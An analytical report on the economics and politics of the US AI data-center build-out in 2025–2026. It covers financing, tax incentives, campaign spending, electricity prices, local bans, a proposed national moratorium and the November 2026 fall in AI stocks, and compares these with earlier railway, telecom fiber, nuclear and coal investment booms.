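Chipmakers and AI developers both want more computing capacity, but their interests can conflict. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied for permission to sell more advanced chips to China, and that December President Trump agreed to allow sales of its H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. Anthropic had argued for strict export controls.

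A regulated utility earns a set return on the money its shareholders put into plants and power lines. If it builds a $3 billion gas plant, half of it with shareholders' money, and the regulator allows a 10% return, the utility earns about $150 million in the first year. That amount is the same whether a nearby data center trains new models or runs old ones.

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) describes how outside investors have joined in as the hyperscalers' spending has outgrown their cash flow. Infrastructure funds, private equity firms and real estate trusts buy stakes in data centers, while banks and private credit funds lend against them. Pension funds invest too. In 2024 CPP Investments, which manages Canada's national pension fund, joined a venture with the data-center company Equinix and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund to raise more than $15 billion for new sites.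 These investors need tenants who can pay for many years. Those who own finished data centers might welcome a ban on new ones.

Many states have waived sales tax on servers to attract data centers. Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, gave up about $928 million in fiscal 2023, according to its legislature's research office. The office found that most of the resulting jobs were in construction. Local governments also collect property taxes from the sites. Neither the jobs nor the property taxes depend on how capable the AI models are.

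### Output and jobs

The build-out has had a fairly small effect on American output, though politicians often defend it as a source of growth. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to simulate the economy without the build-out. By the third quarter of 2026, data-center spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of gross domestic product (GDP). About one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which doesn't count as American output, so the build-out alone had raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

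The stock market boom that came with the build-out had a similar effect, because people spend more when their shares rise. Together, they had raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Furman's simulation implies that if both ended, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second, well short of a recession. He cautions that this is only one model. The simulation also leaves out any productivity gains from using AI, which Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find to be small so far.

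The effect on construction workers is much larger. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment linked to data centers has grown by 319,000 jobs more than the wider industry's trend since 2022 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). In June the figure was 212,000. These jobs end when a project is finished, so builders and their unions need a steady supply of new projects. They also have fewer alternatives than usual, since Furman notes that spending on nonresidential construction other than data centers and power fell 13% in a year, after adjusting for costs, and spending on factories fell 22%.

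These figures suggest that the country as a whole could absorb the end of the boom fairly easily, but particular groups would lose a lot. Such groups often have more political influence than their share of the economy would imply.

### Federal help and the OpenAI backstop

The federal government has mostly helped with permits, power and taxes. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up environmental reviews for large data centers and the power equipment they need, and to make federal land available. The order covered projects that would add more than 100 megawatts of demand or cost at least $500 million. That November the Energy Department lent Constellation $1 billion to help restart Three Mile Island.

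A tax law from the same July lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the first year. If a $40 billion site includes $28 billion of chips and other equipment, deducting the equipment all at once is worth about $0.9 billion more to the owner than deducting it on the normal schedule, assuming a 21% tax rate and a 10% required return. The owner gets this benefit whether it uses the chips for research or to serve customers.

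In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, servers and grid equipment. On November 5 its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a government "backstop" could help finance its chips. If the government guaranteed to repay the loans when OpenAI couldn't, lenders would accept lower interest and lend a larger share of the chips' cost.

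Such a guarantee could make weak projects look worthwhile. If the guarantee lowered the return investors required from 10% to 6%, the $40 billion site would need only about $12.5 billion a year in revenue instead of $13.6 billion. A company that expected $13 billion would then build the site, and taxpayers would bear much of the loss if revenue fell short.

Friar withdrew the remark within hours, saying the word had muddied her point. The next day David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout and said other American companies could replace any developer that failed. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centers, though it had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories.

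Critics feared that OpenAI was becoming *too big to fail*, meaning that the government would have to rescue it because its collapse would do so much damage. Investors who expect a rescue have less reason to be careful, so they may keep funding bad projects even if no rescue comes. Sacks's answer is convincing for the failure of one developer but less so for a crisis across the industry. Furman's estimates suggest that even the end of the boom need not cause a recession. But Van Nieuwerburgh warns that the new financing increases debt and makes obligations harder to see, and a chain of defaults could do more harm than a fall in construction.

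### Campaign money

AI companies and investors have spent heavily on elections, mostly through super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the biggest donors.

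A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Through that backing, Anthropic, which owes about $900 billion for computing, has financed candidates who favor more regulation. The safeguards fall well short of a pause, so supporting them does not make Anthropic an opponent of scaling.

The two sides fought hardest in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, a law on the safety of advanced AI models. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

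Both networks then mostly avoided close races. An analysis by The Intercept, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), found that only 5% of their direct spending by late October had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future's most expensive contested general election was the Senate race in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million on the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million across 68 congressional seats. Altman conceded in October that AI money in politics was not working.

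The campaign for national AI rules has had mixed results. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft a national law to replace them. Although the administration favored fast AI development, it was unwilling to use that law against local opponents of data-center construction. The order told the advisers not to override state rules on data centers, apart from general permitting reforms.

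### Electricity prices and local bans

Opponents of data centers complain about noise, water use and pollution, among other things, but their most widely shared complaint is the cost of electricity. The best evidence that data centers raise this cost comes from PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds auctions in which power plant owners offer to have their plants available in a future year. For the year beginning in June 2025, the price rose about ninefold, and PJM's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the total cost to existing and expected data centers. Utilities passed much of that cost on to households.

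Data centers can hold down electricity prices in some places by spreading the grid's fixed costs over more electricity. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that average prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024. But many areas still had spare capacity in those years, before most of the current build-out. When new demand requires expensive new plants and power lines, other customers are more likely to help pay for them.

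Special tariffs can shift those costs back to the data center. An industry expert cited in *Data center development in flux after midterm election results* (Owens, 2026) thinks that making owners pay utility costs and limiting their use of clean water would ease local opposition and help projects in the long run. An owner that paid more for power would build somewhat less, but it could still use its chips for any purpose.

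Many communities want to keep data centers out altogether. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states sided against data centers on 40 of 41 local measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists 21 of the measures in Ohio and seven in Illinois. Four Ohio communities banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and five banned all data centers. Voters in one Wisconsin community gave themselves the final say over any development costing more than $450 million. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

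Some of the measures were only advisory, and most affected small places that developers could avoid. Whole states are harder to avoid, and in an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers.

### The 2026 midterms

Democrats also won control of Congress. The data-center issue helped them in some important races, although their national victory had many causes. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his Republican opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and beat him. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency groups spent $64 million to keep Brown out of the Senate.

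State governments will probably matter more to the build-out than Congress will. *Democrat wins will slow data center construction* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Texas, Georgia and Ohio elected Democratic governors who had promised to re-examine data-center expansion. The analytics firm Orennia estimates that the election put 191 gigawatts of planned capacity at new risk, mostly in those three states (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*).

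That figure is higher than the 183 gigawatts Van Nieuwerburgh expects the country to complete by 2032, so it must include many projects that developers would not have finished soon, if at all. When AEP Ohio made data centers pay for the capacity they reserved, requests fell by more than half. A governor who blocks a speculative project does not reduce future computing capacity.

Cancellations are better evidence, and they had begun to rise before the election. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, reports that planned investments worth an estimated $64 billion stopped in the third quarter. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a one-gigawatt campus at $41 billion, so $64 billion would pay for about 1.6 gigawatts. If the estimate leaves out the chips, which are about two-thirds of the cost, it represents nearly 5 gigawatts. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the country will add an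 average of almost 6 gigawatts a quarter, so the losses are large enough to matter unless developers move the projects to places with less opposition.

### A national moratorium and AI safety

In the spring of 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop construction of AI data centers nationwide. Sanders cited job losses, the concentration of power and AI's possible threat to humanity's survival. The bill would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections.

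Some people who share his fears about AI think the bill would achieve little, because existing data centers would keep running and developers could shift more of their current computing power to research. They think even a year's freeze might delay the most advanced models by only a few months.

The research equation that Tadepalli used gives a similar answer. If computing stayed flat for a year instead of growing 2.5-fold, and research labor were the same either way, developers would make about 19% less progress that year. At the frozen level of computing, they would need about three more months to make up the difference, or between seven and eight months if AI did all the research labor on the same chips. A real moratorium might have less effect in its first year, because owners could still install new chips in finished buildings.

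Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, opposes the bill for nearly the opposite reason. He expects a construction ban to crash the AI market and halt progress in the United States, and money and talent to then regroup in another country. A treaty could prevent that, but it would take far longer to negotiate than a domestic ban would take to pass. He thinks the coalition behind the bill is united mainly by hostility to AI companies, so it would probably pass the popular ban and drop the parts that safety advocates care about most, such as export controls and limits on AI use inside the companies. Moderate Democrats have been hostile to the bill too. Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked it within hours of its introduction, with phrases such as "idiocy" and "China First".

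Supporters of a pause reply that a delay of even a few months would be valuable if researchers and governments used it well, and that a longer ban would help more. They also think the movement against AI will exist whether or not safety advocates join it, so advocates should try to influence its demands. Their point about timing is reasonable, but they don't address Leicht's doubts about how much influence advocates would have. A cap on research computing would slow development more directly, without halting construction.

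### The fall in AI stocks

Two days after the election, on Thursday, November 5, American stocks had their worst day since April 2025. The S&P 500 index of large companies fell 4.4%, and the Nasdaq-100, which is mostly technology companies, lost 6.4%, or about $2.3 trillion. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, lists the main losers:

| Company | Business | Change on November 5 |
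|---|---|---|
| AMD | Chips | Down 17.3% |
| CoreWeave | Renting out AI chips | Down 9.8% |
| Nvidia | Chips | Down 9.3% |
| GE Vernova | Power equipment | Down 7.5% |
| Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet | Cloud computing and other services | Down between 2% and 4% each |

Trump blamed the Democrats' victory for the fall in AI stocks. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, disagree, because the stocks had already been falling for weeks. On October 14, Gartner warned that spending on AI infrastructure far exceeded the revenue it would bring in. CoreWeave's shares then fell 17%. Moadel (2026), in *CoreWeave Sinks 11%, Nebius Tumbles 9%*, describes another fall on October 30, after Microsoft reported lower capital spending than investors expected and Alphabet reported that it had paid out $9 billion more cash than it took in.

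The market's rise on the day after the election also counts against Trump's explanation. Investors knew the main results by Wednesday, when the Dow Jones index rose 3%, its best performance after a midterm since 1982. But they may not have immediately understood what the results meant for data centers. On Thursday, *Microsoft Scraps Plans to Expand Texas Data Center Project* (2026), a summary of other media reports by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, said Microsoft had abandoned an expansion with the British neocloud Nscale and linked the decision to the Democratic victory in the Texas governor's race. Such news could explain why investors reacted a day late.

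CoreWeave's fall fits both explanations, limits on construction and doubts about revenue. If investors had feared only a limit on construction, companies with chips already running should have gained from the shortage. But CoreWeave also needs new data centers to fulfill its contracts, and its interest payments had more than doubled in a year, to $640 million a quarter. For a company with that much debt, the effects of permit trouble and revenue doubts are hard to separate. The earlier falls make doubts about revenue the better explanation for the decline as a whole, though the election may well have determined when the worst day came. Nvidia kept falling after that day, and the resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, on November 12 for unrelated reasons probably contributed.

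Companies have changed individual projects more than their overall budgets. Caixin's *美国数据中心股持续遭抛售 下半年20余个项目被取消* (2026) counted more than 20 American projects cancelled in the second half of the year. Microsoft's $5 billion cut came in October, before the election. None of the four largest hyperscalers appears to have lowered its overall budget since then, and most will next update investors in late January. Their existing contracts would also make a sudden cut difficult.

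According to CFi.CN's *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast of neoclouds' capital spending from 2027 through 2030 by about 40%, to $755 billion, citing problems with financing, permits and construction. It cut its forecast for Microsoft by 11% and for Amazon by 2%. Neoclouds have the least cash of their own, so they would be the first to stop building if lenders became cautious.

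MacCarthy and Klaus think the backlash could help AI developers. Each now buys computing to keep up with its rivals, and if none can get much more, they can all spend less on training and concentrate on serving paying customers. That is possible, but scarce computing might also make them compete harder for what remains.

### Limits on construction and limits on AI

Data-center owners and their suppliers have campaigned openly for faster permits, cheaper power and lower taxes. They have had considerable success in Washington but much less in the towns where they want to build. Utilities, builders and lenders do not seem to have campaigned against safety testing, caps on research computing or waiting periods for new models. Those measures would leave their contracts in place, so these companies have little reason to oppose them.

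Opposition to limits on AI development has come mainly from people who invest in AI models. Leading the Future's largest known donors are venture capitalists and an OpenAI executive. Meta is an important exception because it owns many data centers. In 2025 it started its own super PACs to support state politicians who favor light regulation of AI. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races.

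Meta would probably have opposed AI regulation even without its data-center investment. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz objected, and the governor vetoed it. Most of the current data-center and power contracts were signed later. They may have given these companies a stronger motive to oppose regulation, but nobody has measured how much stronger.

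There is good evidence that owners of data-center and power assets resist limits on construction, but only weak evidence that owning them leads them to resist limits on AI development. Their restraint on development limits is also largely untested, because Congress has not come close to passing a strict cap on research. Lenders and utilities could stay neutral about a cap that let tenants keep paying their bills. But if a long halt in development left Anthropic unable to pay for its computing, the companies that had built and financed data centers for it would have a strong reason to want the halt lifted.

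## What earlier infrastructure booms show

AI companies have not yet been through a long fall in revenue, so nobody knows whether their data centers would keep them scaling through one. Railway companies, telecom carriers and electric utilities have been through such falls, and their experience shows two outcomes that people often confuse. Sometimes the owners fail but the assets stay in use, usually under a new owner who bought them cheaply. At other times the owners abandon the assets. Investors can lose everything either way, but the capacity survives only in the first case. Scaling also depends on whether anyone builds more.

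### British railways in the 1840s

In 1847, the peak year of the British Railway Mania, investors put about £44 million into railways, when the national government's budget was about £50 million. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, calculates that the same share of the American economy would have been more than $1 trillion. Elsewhere, Odlyzko puts total spending over about five years at the equivalent of $4–5 trillion. Individual investors, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters, supplied almost all of the money.

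A railway needed Parliament's approval before it could force landowners to sell. Parliament approved 4,538 miles of new line in 1846 but only 8 miles in 1850, after share prices had collapsed. Yet investment in 1850 was higher than in any year before 1845. Odlyzko explains that shareholders had lost their enthusiasm, but so much money had gone into the lines that finishing them for a small return seemed better than abandoning them and getting nothing.

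Figures in *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko 2012) show why finishing a line could make sense. Promoters promised that new lines would cost about £20,000 a mile and bring in £2,000 a mile each year. Actual costs were 50% to 100% higher, and revenue was mostly between £1,000 and £1,500. Suppose a line cost £35,000 a mile and brought in £1,250, of which 63% was profit, as the East Anglian Railway's promoters had forecast for their line. It would earn about £790 a mile each year, or 2.3% of its cost. But a company that had already spent half the money would earn 4.5% on the other half. Government bonds then paid a little over 3%, so the line was worth finishing even though it had not been worth starting.

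Companies did not build all the railway lines Parliament approved. Parliament approved about 9,400 miles from 1844 through 1847, but the network grew by only about 4,650 miles between 1844 and 1851. Some of the unbuilt lines opened later, but promoters dropped many, probably before spending much.

An index of railway shares fell 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849, and average revenue per mile fell 40% between 1845 and 1850 as less profitable lines opened. Lenders mostly avoided losses, because Parliament had limited how much the companies could borrow, and very few companies went bankrupt.

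Britain's railways stayed in use, but the boom left them poorly laid out. The financial historian William Quinn told Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, that the network was very inefficient compared with those that European governments had planned, and that this still causes problems. Odlyzko (2022), in *The railway mania of the 1860s*, finds that a second boom added about as much track as the first. The existing lines had not been enough to sustain the earlier pace of construction, which was slower for more than a decade before investors responded to new hopes of profit and new ways of raising money.

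The basic technology survived, and steam trains ran on British main lines until 1968. But a large investment did not protect every technical choice. The Great Western Railway had built its lines with rails about seven feet apart, while most other companies used a narrower gauge. It converted the last of its broad-gauge track in 1892 because connecting with other railways was worth more than keeping the broad gauge.

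### Telecom fiber around 2000

American telecom companies spent more than $100 billion on fiber-optic cable between 1998 and 2000, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025). Many of them believed that Internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was actually doubling about once a year.

Even that overstated the growth in demand for cable, because the Internet was still a small part of the traffic. Odlyzko (2002), in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, breaks down American long-distance bandwidth at the end of 1997. The Internet used 10% and was growing 100% a year, private data lines used 45% and were growing 40%, and voice calls used 45% and were growing 10%. Over four years, total demand would therefore multiply by:

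0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 4

Over the same four years, carriers increased the length of fiber fivefold. New equipment let each strand carry many colors of light at once, which raised its capacity about a hundredfold. Total capacity therefore grew roughly 500-fold while demand grew fourfold, and the resulting glut was due much more to better technology than to extra cable.

*Dark fiber* (2017) cites an estimate by the journalist Om Malik that $750 billion vanished in the telecom crash. That is several times the cost of the cables, so it must include much lost share value. Even carriers with sensible forecasts failed. Global Crossing, which laid cables under the Atlantic, had planned for demand to double each year. In *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, an email discussion among network engineers, Odlyzko attributes the failure partly to the company's belief that competitors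 would struggle to get undersea cable, ships and permits. Competitors got them, and prices fell. Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002, but its network kept carrying traffic and eventually passed to another carrier, Level 3.

The fate of the unused, or "dark", fiber is less certain. ISE Magazine's *The Perils of Irrational Exuberance* reports that the industry eventually used all of it. Odlyzko's impression is that companies never used much of it, because better fiber became available. Carriers had often buried four conduits and filled only one, and some later pulled new fiber through the empty ones. In reply, Magorian (2023) pointed out that most of the old long-distance fiber was a standard type that should still work. But working fiber can sit unused, and Odlyzko had asked the engineers for hard data from even one large carrier and received none. Odlyzko's account is at least more specific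 about what the carriers did.

If he is right, the trenches and conduits were the lasting part of the investment, and some of the fiber inside them was never used. Carriers still replaced it with more fiber, so the crash did not lead them to a different technology.

### Light-water reactors

A light-water reactor uses ordinary water to carry away heat and to slow the neutrons that keep the nuclear reaction going. Other designs use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, or combine a gas with graphite. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* notes that in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate. Light-water reactors became dominant instead, and they still account for most new reactors.

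*Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-In* (1990), by the economist Robin Cowan, offers an explanation for why light-water reactors became dominant. The US Navy chose light water for its submarines in the early 1950s and paid for much of its development. When the government then wanted a civilian power station quickly, the Navy's design was the closest to ready. Each new plant gave manufacturers experience, which improved the next one and made buyers more confident. Subsidies helped spread the design to Europe. By the time other designs were ready for the market, light water was too far ahead for them to catch up.

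Cowan thought the winning design was probably inferior. This is hard to prove because no one has as much experience with the other designs. But the winning design's head start is well documented, and it shows how early investment can decide which version of a technology survives.

US utilities had cancelled 100 nuclear reactors by the end of 1982, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983). These reactors had a total capacity of about 110 gigawatts, or 45% of all the capacity the industry had ordered, and utilities had spent about $10 billion on them. Construction had begun on nearly half of cancelled American reactors, according to the trade magazine POWER (2018).

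Most of the cancelled reactors cost far less than the average. Six reactors belonging to publicly owned utilities accounted for $4.2 billion of the $10 billion total, or $700 million each. The other 94 cost about $62 million each, a small part of the price of a finished plant. Because utilities cancelled most reactors while sunk costs were still modest, the cancellations are weaker evidence that utilities will abandon projects despite large sunk costs than the total suggests.

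Utilities cited lower forecasts of electricity demand for about half the reactor cancellations. Trouble raising money contributed to 44, changing regulations to 37 and cheaper alternatives to 18, with many utilities giving several reasons. The Energy Information Administration thought that finishing many of the cancelled or threatened reactors could have benefited the country, mainly by replacing oil and gas. Utilities depended on outside investors for over half their new capital, and most could sell shares only at prices well below book value, so they may have abandoned some reactors worth finishing because they couldn't raise the money.

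Regulators most often spared shareholders the larger part of a cancelled plant's cost by making customers and taxpayers cover it, which must have made it easier to stop construction. In Washington State, however, bondholders lost money when a public power agency defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds in 1983 after abandoning two reactors.

Most of the reactors that utilities finished ran for decades. One exception, Shoreham on Long Island, New York, cost more than $5 billion and closed in 1989 without operating commercially, because the state and local governments would not accept an evacuation plan. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* reports that no new reactor construction began between 1977 and 2013, but that light-water reactors remain practically the only type built commercially in the country.

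*Entrapment in large technology systems* studies THORP, a British plant for recovering usable material from spent nuclear fuel, and argues that commitments among companies, financiers and the state can keep a technology going long after they should have dropped it. Close ties between the producer and the government protected THORP from markets and voters, whereas American utilities depended on private investors and lost their support.

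### Fossil-fuel power plants

American coal plants had about 317 gigawatts of generating capacity at the end of 2010, close to three times that of all the cancelled reactors. Unruh (2000) tried to explain in *Understanding carbon lock-in* why economies keep using such plants even when cleaner equipment would save money. He argued that the machines and the institutions around them reinforce each other, and called the combination a *techno-institutional complex*.

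In his example, a regulator approves new power plants. The larger system produces cheaper and more reliable electricity, so people use more of it and inventors create new appliances. The regulator then approves more plants to meet the added demand. Meanwhile, universities train engineers for the existing system, banks prefer to lend to companies with a record of success, and unions and industry groups lobby for expansion. Governments tend to protect the system more than any one company in it. The United States sued General Motors under its competition laws while continuing to build the roads GM's cars needed.

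Unruh combines other people's research with historical examples and does not try to measure how strong lock-in is. He thinks it can delay a better technology from taking over but not prevent it. *Assessing carbon lock-in* begins to compare the strength of lock-in and finds it greatest for coal plants, gas plants and vehicles. *A case study of lock in to new CCGT in the UK* argues that new gas plants create inertia even after their owners have recovered the cost.

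Climate researchers estimate the scale of the problem through *committed emissions*, the carbon dioxide that existing equipment will release if it runs for a normal lifetime. For one plant, they multiply its capacity, typical use, emissions per unit of electricity and remaining years. A one-gigawatt coal plant that runs 60% of the time, emits 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour and has 30 years left would release:

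1,000 × 8,760 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 30 ≈ 142 million tonnes

In 2010 Steven Davis, Ken Caldeira and Damon Matthews estimated that the world's existing energy equipment would emit about 496 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over the following 50 years. In 2019 Tong and colleagues put the figure at about 658 billion tonnes, more than the world could then emit and still have a good chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The total had grown even as old plants closed because so many new ones had opened, largely in China.

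The word "committed" can mislead, because no contract requires owners to emit the carbon. The estimates assume that owners will behave as they have in the past, but don't show that they must. If the owner of the one-gigawatt plant closed it after 10 years, it would release 47 million tonnes instead of 142 million.

Many owners have closed their plants. By 2023, American coal capacity had fallen by more than 40%, to about 180 gigawatts, mainly because of cheap natural gas, renewable power and pollution rules. Britain got about 40% of its electricity from coal in 2012 and closed its last coal plant in 2024. But most of these plants were old, and their owners had long since recovered the cost.

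Closures of young plants are better evidence. The utility Vattenfall opened the Moorburg coal plant in Hamburg in 2015 at a cost of about €3 billion. The plant was losing money, and Vattenfall took it off the market in 2021 in return for compensation under Germany's coal phase-out. Operating costs, a carbon price and the payment to close led Vattenfall to give up the plant after only six years, despite the very large sunk cost.

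One kind of failure can follow the other, as happened in Texas. In 2007 investors bought the power company TXU for about $45 billion, including debt, expecting expensive natural gas to keep electricity prices high. Gas became cheap, and the company went bankrupt in 2014. Its coal plants kept running because they still earned more than their avoidable costs. Bankruptcy removed the old debt but did not make the plants cheaper to run, and when electricity prices stayed low, the successor company closed three of them in early 2018, including a unit that had opened only in 2009.

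Coal's decline also slows when demand for electricity rises again. In May 2025 the US Energy Department ordered a Michigan coal plant to stay open just before its planned closure, citing a risk of power shortages. Growing demand from data centers is one reason such orders have political support.

### What kept assets in use

| Case | Investors | Finished assets | New construction | Technical approach |
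|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | Shareholders lost heavily; most lenders did not | Stayed in use | Almost no new approvals by 1850, then another boom in the 1860s | Survived |
| US telecom fiber | Heavy losses and many bankruptcies | Networks stayed in use, but much of the spare fiber may never have been | Slumped, then recovered | Survived |
| US nuclear reactors | Customers and taxpayers shared the cost of cancelled plants | Most ran for decades | No starts from 1977 to 2013 | Light water survived |
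| US coal plants | Mixed, with some bankruptcies | Ran until cheaper power or new rules made them unprofitable | Nearly stopped | Lost ground to gas and renewables |

Finished assets stayed in use when they could earn more than their avoidable costs, regardless of how their investors fared. Railways, cables and reactors are expensive to build but fairly cheap to run, so they usually earned enough to stay in use. Coal plants need fuel every day, so competitors with lower running costs could displace them. AI data centers are closer to the first group because electricity is less than a tenth of a typical site's yearly cost.

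Unfinished projects had much less protection. British investors completed railway lines on which they had already spent a lot but abandoned many others, and American utilities cancelled nearly half the nuclear capacity they had ordered. In all four cases, construction slowed sharply when expected profits fell or the money ran out. Four famous cases are too few to show how often this happens, and the technologies were all useful enough to survive. But the cases make it hard to argue that a large stock of existing assets is enough to keep an industry expanding.

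### What carries over to AI

AI chips do not last long enough to wait for customers in the way that railways and cables could. Suppose only 10% of a new system's capacity is in use and demand doubles every year. The system will be full after:

log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 years

By then, a cable that lasts 25 years has used up 13% of its life, while a chip that lasts five or six years has used up more than half and has also lost value to newer chips. A glut of chips would therefore do more lasting damage to its owners than a glut of fiber, although chips are scarce in 2026. Buildings and power connections could sit unused for much longer, like the empty conduits.

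The short life of chips also limits how much past investment affects the pace of AI development. Britain would still have had a railway network in 1880 if nobody had laid another mile of track after 1850, but AI companies have to keep buying chips just to maintain their computing capacity.

The largest owners are also much richer than most of their predecessors. *The Capex Cycle* (2026), a comparison with the telecom boom, notes that AI companies were paying for most of the build-out from the cash their businesses earned. By September 2026 the four largest hyperscalers had little of that cash left after investment, but they still had large profitable businesses. They could finish a half-built site even if lenders lost confidence, which American utilities often could not do. Unruh would expect them to use their money this way, because he argues that successful companies tend to put their profits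 into what they already do well. He notes that American companies financed nearly 90% of their investment internally between 1952 and 1995.

Strong owners could therefore keep scaling going for longer after its prospects had worsened. They could also stop without being forced to by bankruptcy, and would be less likely to sell their assets cheaply to newcomers. Kayser-Bril credits the aftermath of the dot-com boom with giving projects such as Wikipedia room to grow. A bust that left the hyperscalers in control of their data centers might leave less room for such projects. Neoclouds, which depend on borrowing, are more like the telecom carriers.

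Harford reports that Odlyzko is unimpressed by comparisons between railways and AI, because people in the 1840s at least understood what railways were supposed to do. This is a good reason to distrust any forecast of AI revenue based on railway traffic. It matters less for predicting what owners do when revenue disappoints, since railway and data-center owners both have to weigh the remaining revenue against the costs they could avoid by shutting down.

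The history of reactors applies best to how AI models are trained. Light-water reactors kept their lead through more than 30 years without new American construction because the designs, rules and trained people behind them outlasted the boom. AI developers who paused and later resumed would probably return to familiar methods for similar reasons. But a utility may keep a reactor for 60 years, while data-center owners choose new chips every few years, so a rival training method would have many more chances to be adopted.
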